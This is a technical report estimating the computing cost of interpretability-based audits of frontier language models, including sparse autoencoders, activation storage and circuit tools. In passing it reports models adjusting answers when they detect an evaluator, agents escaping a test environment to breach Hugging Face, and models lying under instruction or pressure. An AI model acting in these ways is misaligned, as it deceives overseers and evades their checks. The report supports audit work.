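# Compute budgets for interpretability-based audits of frontier models

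## What is an interpretability-based audit, and how is its computing cost counted?

An interpretability-based audit is an independent examination of an AI model that uses the model's internal activity as evidence, as well as its answers. The auditor is someone other than the company that built the model, such as a nonprofit evaluator, a government institute or a hired firm. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained model represent and how they produce its behaviour. This report covers audits of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

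Many people use "audit" more broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers whole companies' safety and security practices and grades audits by levels of assurance. Examining the model is only one part of such an audit. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told him that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Computing is therefore only part of the cost of an audit, though it is probably the easiest part to count.

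### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. Each layer updates the list, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens, and the model uses the last layer's output to assign a probability to every possible next token. Researchers call the list that a layer produces for one token an activation. The layers compute activations using parameters (also called weights), which are numbers the model learns in training. The model computes new activations for each text, but its parameters stay fixed after training. Llama-3.3 70B, a Meta model whose parameters anyone can download, has about 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, and each of its activations is a list of 8,192 numbers.

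A dense model like this one uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, layers contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them, called its active parameters, for any one token. The amount of computation scales with the number of active parameters, but the machine still has to hold all 671 billion in memory.

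### What looking inside adds

Testing a model's answers is enough when they contain the information the auditor wants. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three audits in which the answers contained very different amounts of this information. In each, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the audited model's data, and varied how much of the model's interior the probe received, how much data it had and how large it was.

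The first probe estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to the hidden layers (the ones between input and output) cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, because that difference is a property of the outputs. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10.

In the second audit, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. A probe that saw only the yes-or-no prediction scored an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or how much data it had. AUROC measures how well a detector separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Access to the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by another 0.05. These were tiny classifiers with five input features, so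 the sizes of the gains probably don't carry over to a frontier model. But a probe that saw only the output might fail there for the same reason, since an output chosen to look normal doesn't by itself reveal the substitution.

The third audit used real language models, including Llama-3.3 70B, and tested whether the probe could detect lies in their replies. With no hidden layers and 3,000 labelled transcripts, the probe reached an average AUROC of 0.90. With one hidden layer, it reached 0.92 from 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. Layers further from the output added 0.01 or less each. A system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) had ordered the lies, which may have made them easier to spot than lies that arise in other ways.

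Auditors also face models that behave differently when examined. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that frontier models adapt to the user's identity, and that their answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko. But older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized such a user, and newer ones no longer do, so an auditor who reads only text has less evidence. Activations are one of the few other sources.

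### Levels of access

What an auditor can examine depends on the access the developer gives. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs, sometimes along with the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's activations, weights or gradients (numbers showing how a small change inside the model would change its output). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) says white-box access allows stronger attacks on the model, more thorough interpretation, and fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. The paper distinguishes both kinds of access from "outside-the-box" access to the developer's code, documents, data and internal test findings.

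People use these labels differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts access to source code and the training procedure as white-box, while Casper and colleagues class it as outside-the-box. A law or contract that grants "white-box access" without defining it could mean either. Only the narrower meaning (access to activations, gradients or weights) matters for computing cost.

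The same 2024 work argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Investigators do not always have even this access. Goyal and colleagues point out that after OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only outside investigators could not query the main model involved.

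An interpretability-based audit needs at least access to the model's activations. Who pays for the chips depends on the arrangement. An auditor who receives the weights has to rent machines big enough to run the model, while one who works inside the developer's systems can use the developer's machines, if the developer allots any. The audit takes the same amount of computation either way.

### From tokens to FLOPs

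The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication or an addition. Running a model takes about 2N FLOPs per token, where N is the number of active parameters, because each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition. For Llama-3.3 70B, that is 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion FLOPs per token. DeepSeek-V3 has more than nine times as many parameters in total, but only 37 billion are active for each token, so it takes 2 × 37 billion = 74 billion FLOPs per token, about half as much.

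Training takes about 6N FLOPs per token. Running the model forward takes 2N. The training program then works backwards through the layers to calculate how the error depends on each activation and on each parameter, and each of these two calculations takes about another 2N. Training Llama-3.3 70B on a billion tokens would take 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, compared with 1.4 × 10²⁰ to run it over the same text. The 6N rule also gives a first estimate for training the auditor's own tools, where N is the tool's parameter count.

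Both rules leave out the work of comparing each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. For a text of T tokens, this adds roughly 2 × L × d × T FLOPs per token, where L is the number of layers and d the length of an activation. On Llama-3.3 70B, a text of 2,000 tokens adds 2 × 80 × 8,192 × 2,000, or about 2.6 billion FLOPs per token. This is only about 2% of the 2N term, so the simple rule is fine for short chats. At around 100,000 tokens, the extra work is as large as the 2N term, which makes the rule a poor estimate for the long records that AI agents leave behind.

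### From FLOPs to dollars

Auditors usually rent computing by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one AI chip for one hour. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second in the 16-bit number format common for this work. Real programs run well below this peak because chips spend time waiting for data. Assuming 40% of peak, an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ per hour.

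EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two H100 rental prices for mid-October 2026. An index of completed rentals from specialised cloud firms stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, and the median advertised rate across 36 listings was $3.53. The two figures come from different data, so the gap between them does not cleanly measure a discount. The index gives more weight to high-volume rentals, so a small auditor who needs a few chips for a week may well pay closer to the advertised rate.

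At $2.74 per GPU-hour, 10¹⁸ FLOPs cost about $1.90. Running Llama-3.3 70B over a billion tokens takes (1.4 × 10²⁰) ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 97 GPU-hours, or roughly $270 ($340 at the advertised rate). Training it on a billion tokens takes about 292 GPU-hours and costs about $800. Only the rental prices are reported figures. The 40% utilization is an assumption, and at 20% every cost doubles. An auditor should expect 20% or less when the model writes new text instead of processing existing text. The model produces its reply one token at a time, and unless it is answering many prompts at once, the chip spends most of each step fetching parameters from memory.

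Memory also sets a minimum cost. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a standard server of eight holds 640. DeepSeek-V3 needs 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so the auditor has to rent two servers, or sixteen chips, at about $44 an hour, even for an afternoon's test of a few hundred prompts. Counting FLOPs will therefore understate the cost of small audits of very large models.

### The four parts of the bill

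| Part of the bill | What sets the cost | When it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | 2N FLOPs per token, plus storage | Once per model for a general collection, and again for each new batch of transcripts |
| Training the analysis tools | About 6 FLOPs per tool parameter for each training example | Once per model for a general tool, once per behaviour for a probe |
| Running tests on the model | 2N FLOPs per token for every rerun, 6N for fine-tuning | Per behaviour |
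| Labelling and reading results | Wages, or the price of another model's tokens | Per behaviour and per finding |

To record activations, the auditor runs the model over a set of texts and saves the layers' outputs. The storage this requires is easier to overlook than the computation. At two bytes per number, one layer's activation for one token in Llama-3.3 70B takes about 16 kilobytes, so a billion tokens take about 16 terabytes per layer.

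The compute needed to train interpretability tools varies widely. The largest lie-detection probes that Goyal and colleagues trained had 30,000 parameters. One pass over 3,000 transcripts takes 6 × 30,000 × 3,000 = 5.4 × 10⁸ FLOPs, and a hundred such passes take less compute than Llama-3.3 70B uses to process one token. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary, can take far more compute to train because they can have billions of parameters.

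The study measures compute by the number of parameters in the probe. This leaves out running the audited model over the transcripts, which is nearly all of the arithmetic in such an audit. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 AUROC, and the study concludes that more compute helps lie detection little. That finding is about probe size and is not evidence that internal audits need little computing.

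Recorded activations show what accompanies a behaviour, which may not be what causes it. To find causes, the auditor has to intervene. In activation patching, the auditor replaces one internal activation and reruns the model to see whether its behaviour changes. Each replacement requires another run, so ten thousand replacements on a 1,000-token text require processing 10 million tokens. On Llama-3.3 70B, that takes 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or about one GPU-hour. This part of the compute total also includes ordinary tests of the model's answers.

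Then somebody has to label the training examples and interpret the findings. The auditor pays either staff or another AI model's provider for this work, and neither staff rates nor token prices depend on the size of the audited model. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rental prices rose during 2026 while token prices fell sharply because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. For an auditor who can leave much of the labeling and interpretation to another model, that work has become cheaper while renting GPUs has become more expensive.

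### One-off and repeated costs

The total compute for auditing one model is roughly F + B × b + T × t, where F is the compute the auditor uses once per model, B is the number of behaviours under test, b is the compute per behaviour, T is the number of transcripts to check, and t is the compute per transcript. On Llama-3.3 70B, t is very small. A 2,000-token transcript takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, so a million take about 194 GPU-hours, or $530. If the developer saves activations while serving users, most of this compute is unnecessary because the model has already processed the transcripts.

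The evidence suggests that a lie-detecting probe does not belong under F, as something settled once for a given model. With the most data and the fullest access, the probes that Goyal and colleagues trained averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie in their training data and 0.67 on other types. The probes for Llama and Mistral fell to about chance on one of those other types, in which a model under pressure chooses a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. More training data often made the transfer worse. B therefore has to count kinds of lying separately, at least with probes like these, and each kind needs its own labelled examples. Since training the probe takes almost no compute, most of b in such a case is the work of collecting and labelling those examples.

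The computation counted in F also does not fully carry over to a new model. The four language models in that study each needed a separate probe, and a tool fitted to one model's activations generally will not fit another's. When a developer trains a successor, the auditor has to record new activations and at least recheck every tool, and may have to repeat most of the computation counted in F.

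## What does it cost to learn a model's internal features, and how does that grow with its size?

Most of an auditor's one-time computation for each model goes into a general tool for reading activations, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning, because it responds to several unrelated things and each concept is spread over many numbers. A common hypothesis is that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations. This would let the model represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, as long as only a few are active at once. An SAE is meant to recover those directions.

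### How an SAE learns

To train an SAE, the auditor picks a place in the model and records the activation x there for every token of a large body of text. An encoder multiplies x, a list of d numbers, by a table of learned weights and sets most of the results to zero. The M values that come out, nearly all of them zero, form a list f. Researchers call each one a latent. A decoder multiplies f by a second table to get x̂, an attempt to rebuild x. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write this as

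f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec,

where σ zeroes the small values, W_enc and W_dec are the two tables, and the b terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(number of nonzero latents),

so the SAE has to rebuild x accurately while using few latents. A larger λ gives a sparser description and a worse reconstruction. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and kept a fixed number of the largest latents for each token, which lets the researcher choose the sparsity directly. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for, so the latents have no names until someone labels them.

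Each table holds d × M numbers, so an SAE has about 2·d·M parameters. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, training it on T tokens takes about

12·d·M·T FLOPs.

We can check the formula against a timing that Lieberum and colleagues published. Their training program processed a batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE with 131,072 latents in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. If the activations came from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with d = 3,584, the formula gives 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOPs for the batch. That is about 52% of the chips' peak capacity in that time, close to the 50.8% they reported.

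Much of this arithmetic is multiplication by zero. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips the zeros everywhere except in the encoder's forward pass, which has to compute every latent to find out which ones are large. In theory, this reduces the compute by up to a factor of six, to 2·d·M·T. The estimates below use the full 12·d·M·T, so an auditor with very efficient code might need less compute.

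Llama-3.3 70B has d = 8,192, so an SAE with 16 times as many latents has 131,072. Training this SAE on one layer's activations over 8 billion tokens takes 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or about 72 GPU-hours and $200 at the utilization and rental price assumed earlier. Running the model over those tokens to get the activations takes 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 780 GPU-hours and $2,100. For a single layer and an SAE of this modest size, collecting the activations costs about eleven times as much as training.

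Learning features is very cheap at small scale. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) measured about 12 hours on one H100, or about $33, for each SAE trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Its SAEs for synthetic data trained much faster because they didn't require running a language model.

### From one layer to all of them

An auditor who doesn't know where in the model to look may want an SAE at every layer. In a standard dense model, each layer has about 12·d² parameters: 4·d² in the part that compares tokens and 8·d² in the part that processes each token separately. The whole model therefore has N ≈ 12·L·d². Now let the dictionary be k times as wide as the activation, so that M = k·d. One layer costs

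12·d·(k·d)·T = 12·k·d²·T,

and L layers cost

k·(12·L·d²)·T ≈ k·N·T.

This covers one site per layer, where a site is a place in the layer at which the auditor reads activations. For Llama-3.3 70B with k = 16 and 8 billion tokens, it comes to 9.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 6,200 GPU-hours and $17,000. (Adding up the 80 layers individually gives 8% less, because 12·L·d² is 64 billion for this model, not 70 billion.) Training the SAEs also now takes more compute than collecting the activations, rather than less. One run of the model supplies the activations for every layer and takes 2·N·T FLOPs, so training the SAEs takes k/2 times as much, or eight times here.

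Training the model took about 6·N·D FLOPs, where D is the number of training tokens. Dividing the SAE compute, k·N·T, by this gives k·T/(6·D), which doesn't depend on N. Meta trained Llama-3.3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the SAEs for all 80 layers would take about 0.14% as much compute as the training run. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the tokens, would need a hundred times the training compute but only ten times the SAE compute, so the SAE share would drop to 0.014%.

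For mixture-of-experts models, N in this formula should be 12·L·d² rather than the total parameter count. Most of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters are in experts, which don't add layers or lengthen activations. Its 61 layers and activations of 7,168 numbers give 12·L·d² ≈ 38 billion, which happens to be close to its 37 billion active parameters. Using 671 billion in k·N·T would make the estimate about 18 times too high.

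### Do larger models need wider dictionaries?

All of this holds k and T fixed while the model grows, and the evidence suggests that this is too hopeful.

The most detailed measurements are still from 2024, when Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small and on a series of models up to GPT-4. The number of tokens needed before an autoencoder stopped improving grew with its number of latents, M, roughly as M^0.6 on GPT-2 small and M^0.65 on GPT-4. Training compute is proportional to latents times tokens, so doubling the latents on GPT-4 multiplied the compute for complete training by about 2^1.65, or 3.1. They argue that the token exponent must eventually rise, because otherwise each latent would get a signal from fewer and fewer tokens. Larger models also needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell less steeply as latents were added.

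The largest SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens from one layer of GPT-4. There was not enough compute to train it until it stopped improving. With its reconstructions in place of the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model with 10% of its pretraining compute. More compute alone seems to close that gap slowly. The paper's 2025 conference version fits the reconstruction error as 0.09 + 0.056·C^−0.084, where C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. On that curve, halving the part of the error that compute can remove takes 2^(1/0.084), or about 3,800 times, as much compute.

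In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The rarer a concept was, the larger the SAE had to be before a latent for it appeared. But 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. Dead latents use compute without describing anything in the model. Better training methods have helped, and only 7% of the latents in OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

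Even with 34 million latents, the Anthropic researchers thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in all the layers. *Quick thoughts on scaling monosemanticity* highlights this passage, supposes the model has 100 layers, and invites the reader to imagine doing all the work 100 times. Anthropic stated in its own summary that finding a full set of features with the methods of the time would take vastly more compute than training the model did.

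The gap between "vastly more" and 0.14% comes from the width of the SAEs. Suppose 8 billion tokens are enough to train an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama-3.3 70B, and that the tokens needed then rise as M^0.65, where M is the number of latents. Training SAEs for all 80 layers would then match the model's training compute at about 7 million latents per layer, with each SAE trained on about 106 billion tokens. Code that skips multiplications by zero would raise that width to about 21 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have already trained SAEs with 16 million and 34 million latents, respectively, on a single layer. An auditor can therefore train a coarse dictionary for every layer with a tiny fraction of the model's training compute, but attempting a complete one would take more compute than training the model did.

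Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it explains. (In a standard dense model this happens once k exceeds 6, since the SAE has 2·k·d² parameters and the layer has 12·d².) They leave open whether the relative compute for dictionary learning grows more slowly or more quickly than the model. The formulas above can narrow the question. If developers make models deeper and wider in the same proportion, L·d grows as N^(2/3), and if they also increase training tokens in proportion to parameters, training compute grows as N². The answer then depends on how many latents a larger model needs.

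| Latents per layer grow in line with | Tokens per SAE | SAE compute for all layers grows as | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size, d | Fixed | N^1.0 | Falls as N^−1.0 |
| Activation size, d | Rise as M^0.65 | N^1.2 | Falls as N^−0.8 |
| Parameters, N | Rise as M^0.65 | N^2.3 | Rises as N^0.3 |

The share stays constant if the number of latents needed per layer grows as about N^0.8. Gao and colleagues showed that larger models need more latents, but their results stop at GPT-4 and concern reconstruction error. An auditor needs the dictionary to contain the concepts relevant to the audit, and the number of latents required for that may grow at a different rate.

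Whether an SAE learns a particular feature also depends on the text used to train it. Sharkey and colleagues describe a finding that SAEs trained on pretraining text generally lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts have one. A larger dictionary would not necessarily fix this, and an auditor might do better to spend the money on more relevant text.

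Reproducibility can also take extra compute. If two auditors train the same SAE from different random starting points, they get partly different dictionaries, which makes it harder for one to check the other's evidence. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a method, ConSDL, that gives much more consistent dictionaries. For each activation, ConSDL searches for a good set of latents in repeated steps, whereas a standard SAE makes one pass through its encoder. ConSDL takes more compute to train, and the search takes up about 69% of each training step.

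### What Gemma Scope spent

The best public record of a large SAE project is Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in July 2024 for its Gemma 2 models. It has more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity, and covers every layer of the 2B and 9B models. According to the announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the project used about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute used to generate distillation labels (a larger model's predictions, which the 9B model was trained on). The paper by Lieberum and colleagues gives the project's compute as over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. Both figures work out to roughly 6.5 × 10²² FLOPs, or about 45,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $124,000 at the October 2026 price.

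This is far above the fraction of a percent that k·T/(6·D) gives, because the project repeated the training across layers, sites and sparsity levels. Training one SAE with 131,072 latents on 8 billion tokens from one site in one layer of the 9B model takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which is about 31 GPU-hours, or 0.01% of the model's training compute. Covering all 42 layers raises the share to 0.4%. Lieberum and colleagues read activations at three sites in each layer, which raises it to 1.4%. The sites are the output of the part that compares tokens, the output of the part that processes tokens separately, and the running total that passes to the next layer. They also trained each SAE at several sparsity levels, about five on average judging by the totals, which raises the share to 6.9%. The rest of the project adds up as follows, with every share calculated here from their published settings.

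| Part of Gemma Scope | Latents | Tokens | Share of Gemma 2 9B's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B model, all layers and sites | 131,072 | 8 billion | 6.9% |
| Very wide SAEs at three layers of the 9B and three of the 2B | 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 4.1% |
| 2B model, all layers and sites | 65,536 | 8 billion | 1.3% |
| Narrower dictionaries, intermediate widths, the 27B model and the chat version of the 9B | 16,384 to 524,288 | 4 or 8 billion | 1.5% |
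| Total | | | 13.8% |

The total is close enough to the reported 15% to suggest that the 12·d·M·T rule works at this scale. An auditor could spend much less. The million-latent SAEs took over a quarter of the compute, although only six of the layers got them. Training SAEs at one site per layer, with one width and one sparsity level, would cost about $3,600 for the whole 9B model.

Google DeepMind's release was broad because many research groups with different needs would use it. An auditor has a narrower purpose, but choosing a single setting is risky. Lieberum and colleagues write that researchers have no agreed measure of an SAE's quality, so it's hard to know beforehand which sparsity will give the most useful latents. Trying a few settings at a few layers before one full pass would probably be a sensible compromise.

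Storage was the other large requirement. The project saved about 20 pebibytes (PiB) of activations, which Google DeepMind likens to a million copies of English Wikipedia. At four bytes per number, 8 billion activations from one site in one layer of the 9B model take about 100 tebibytes (TiB), and all the sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models take about 17 PiB. Training a single SAE on the 9B model without waiting for data also required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, so the team built shared servers that fed several training jobs from one read.

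Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once, though the exact figures depend on the model and the infrastructure. For a model as small as Gemma 2 9B, an auditor who rents everything may well find the opposite. Running that model over 8 billion tokens takes about 100 GPU-hours, or $280. Saving 100 TiB of activations is cheaper only if storage costs less than about $2.50 per terabyte for the whole period, and the large cloud firms charge more than that for one month. Storage makes more sense for larger models because the compute needed for each activation grows with the parameter count N, while the activation's size grows only with the model's width d. Each stored terabyte therefore replaces more GPU time. At two bytes per number, a terabyte of activations from Llama-3.3 70B would cost about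 $16 to regenerate.

### Recording a trillion-parameter model

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has done the collecting step on a much larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a mixture-of-experts design and about a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording activations from one layer over 3 billion tokens. Each eight-GPU server processed 14,000 tokens a second, so ten servers finished in about six hours. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes. Goodfire estimates that a more naive program would have needed closer to a week on the same machines.

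Goodfire achieved this speed by modifying SGLang, an open-source program for serving large models quickly. SGLang merges requests from many users and splits long texts into pieces, which makes it hard to tell which activation belongs to which token. The modified program therefore also saved the information needed to put the texts back together. It copied activations off the chips while the model kept running, and it only processed existing text, which is faster than generating new text.

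Ten servers running for six hours use 480 GPU-hours. That would cost about $1,300 at the H100 price used here, although Goodfire may have used a different chip. The 2N rule gives a much lower estimate. Kimi K2 has about 32 billion active parameters, so processing 3 billion tokens takes 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or about 133 H100-hours at 40% of peak. If the chips were H100s, they ran at about 11% of peak. An auditor budgeting for a very large mixture-of-experts model should probably multiply the simple estimate for this step by three or four. The compute cost is still small, and the staff time to build such a system may well cost more.

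Goodfire then trained an SAE on the recorded activations and used its latents to steer the model's written reasoning. An SAE with a million latents would take about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to train on this data, or about 190 GPU-hours, so almost any funded auditor could train one on a single layer of a trillion-parameter model. It is less clear whether 3 billion tokens are enough. Goodfire writes that tens of millions suffice for smaller models but that a model of this size needs billions, and it calls this run an initial pass. Gemma Scope used 4 to 16 billion tokens on far smaller models.

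### Replaying stored activations

Part of that disagreement may come from using "tokens" to count two different things. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) distinguishes T, the number of activations an SAE processes in training, from U, the number of different activations on disk. When U is smaller than T, training goes through the stored set T/U times.

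Their main experiment used web text and layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B. They trained 96 SAEs, one for each combination of four dictionary sizes, three values of T and eight values of U from T/128 to T. They scored each SAE by explained variance, the share of the variation in new activations that it reproduces. The score rose quickly as the stored set grew, then levelled off. The table gives the smallest set that came within 0.005 of the best score, with the storage saving in brackets.

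| Latents | T = 128 million | T = 640 million | T = 1.28 billion | Best explained variance at T = 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8 million (16×) | 20 million (32×) | 20 million (64×) | 0.653 |
| 32,000 | 16 million (8×) | 40 million (16×) | 40 million (32×) | 0.681 |
| 64,000 | 16 million (8×) | 80 million (8×) | 80 million (16×) | 0.703 |
| 128,000 | 16 million (8×) | 80 million (8×) | 160 million (8×) | 0.720 |

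For the smallest dictionary at the largest budget, training repeatedly on a smaller set of activations cuts storage from 9.54 TiB to about 153 GiB, which fits on a laptop. The saving shrinks for wider dictionaries because, at the largest budget, the set needed doubles each time the number of latents doubles. Repetition is also less useful for wider dictionaries. Koriagin and colleagues fitted a law in which U activations with R extra passes are worth U·[1 + s·(1 − e^(−R/s))] fresh ones, where s measures how many repeats remain useful. Doubling the number of latents lowers s by about 31%.

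The levelling-off also appeared at two other layers, in three Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, with two other SAE designs, and on mathematical text and Python code. Code needed 40 million different activations out of 640 million, and mathematics needed 80 million. Automatic scores for how easy the latents are to explain stayed high with the smaller sets.

Replaying saves computation only on running the model, because the SAE still has to process all T activations. By the formulas used here, it cuts the total computation for one layer of Llama-3.1 8B about 16-fold with 16,000 latents and 2.7-fold with 128,000. For an auditor who covers every layer, the SAEs account for most of the computation, and replaying with k = 16 can save at most about a ninth of the total. In that case, replaying helps mainly by making the storage manageable.

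Koriagin and colleagues trained each SAE once, so they have no measure of random variation, and they didn't time the full process. Their widest dictionary is also far smaller than those OpenAI and Anthropic used, which had millions of latents. Rare concepts are a bigger worry for auditors, because replaying a stored set can't teach an SAE a concept that the set lacks. Assuming tokens are independent, Koriagin and colleagues give the chance that a set of U tokens lacks a concept as (1 − p)^U, where p is the fraction of tokens in which the concept appears. A concept that appears once in 100 million tokens would then have an 82% chance of being missing from a set of 20 million. An SAE with 16,000 latents would probably miss so rare a concept anyway, but an auditor looking for rare and dangerous behaviour would want a much wider dictionary. That auditor should also be wary of choosing the stored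 set by average reconstruction quality, because losing such a rare concept would hardly change the explained variance.

### Building the model to be readable

Sharkey and colleagues suggest another way to avoid spending compute on both training a model and decomposing it, which is to train models that are easier to decompose. The developer then supplies most of the compute and has to decide to do so before any audit begins.

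Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code while forcing most of the parameters to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). As few as one in a thousand parameters stayed nonzero, so each part of the model connected to only a few others. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and searched for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that could still do each task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. For three tasks, they worked out by hand what the circuit was doing, which took about one researcher-day per task.

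Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and use than ordinary models of similar capability. This is far more than Gemma Scope's 15%, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the method will not produce readable frontier models. They suggest scaling it up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, to learn what kinds of circuit to look for in other models. If the multiple applies to GPT-3's own training compute, that would cost roughly $60 million to $600 million at the rental price used here. The team also had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

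A smaller version might suit auditors better. The OpenAI team also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. In two tests on four-layer models, changing a readable part of the sparse model changed the ordinary model's behaviour in the expected direction, though more weakly in one test. To save compute, the team proposes training such a sparse copy only on a narrow and important set of tasks, such as those involving deception. An auditor with access to the weights could in principle do this without the developer retraining anything.

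In *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (August 2026), Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable models, reports much better scaling from a different design. The developer first labels the training text with more than 33,000 human-understandable concepts, then trains the model together with an extra module just before its output. This module splits the final activation into labelled concepts, concepts the model learned without labels, and a remainder. Because the output step is linear, the contributions of the three parts to each predicted token add up exactly.

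The company trained models across a thousandfold range of compute and measured how accurately the module detects concepts, how well it keeps labelled and discovered concepts apart, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how well each learned concept matches its human label. All four improved with compute. More parameters mainly improved detection and separation, while more data improved the match with human labels. An 8-billion-parameter model scored close to the forecasts from smaller models on three measures and better than forecast on concept separation.

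If this holds at larger sizes, auditors would need little compute to learn features, since the module comes with the model. But the measures test how well the module does what it was trained to do, and Guide Labs has an interest in a favourable result. The module also sits at the end of the model, so it reveals which concepts feed the output but much less about how earlier layers arrived at them. The developer also chooses the list of concepts, so an auditor who suspects a hidden behaviour would have to search the concepts the model discovered by itself and the remainder, which nobody has labelled.

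## How does the cost grow with the number of layers?

Training a separate dictionary for each layer takes about twice as much compute on a model with twice as many layers of the same width. These dictionaries show what each layer represents, but an auditor often also wants to know how those representations affect each other and the model's output, for example whether a latent for "the user works at an AI lab" in layer 20 makes the model's answer more cautious. Researchers answer such questions either by training dictionaries that span several layers or by changing activations and rerunning the model. In their simplest forms, both approaches take compute that grows with the square of the number of layers.

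### Transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token separately. A transcoder has the same shape as an SAE, but it imitates this MLP step by predicting the MLP's output from its input. If the auditor also holds the attention pattern fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on another is a product of known weights. A transcoder has as many parameters as an SAE of the same width, so the single-layer cost formula still applies.

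A concept can persist through many layers, and separate transcoders may then each learn their own copy of it. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of latents from the activations of several layers (or several models) joined together. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies the same idea to computation. Each of its latents reads the model at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write the prediction for layer ℓ as

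ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(j→ℓ)·f_j, summed over every layer j up to ℓ,

where f_j is the list of latents at layer j and W_dec(j→ℓ) is the decoder from layer j to layer ℓ.

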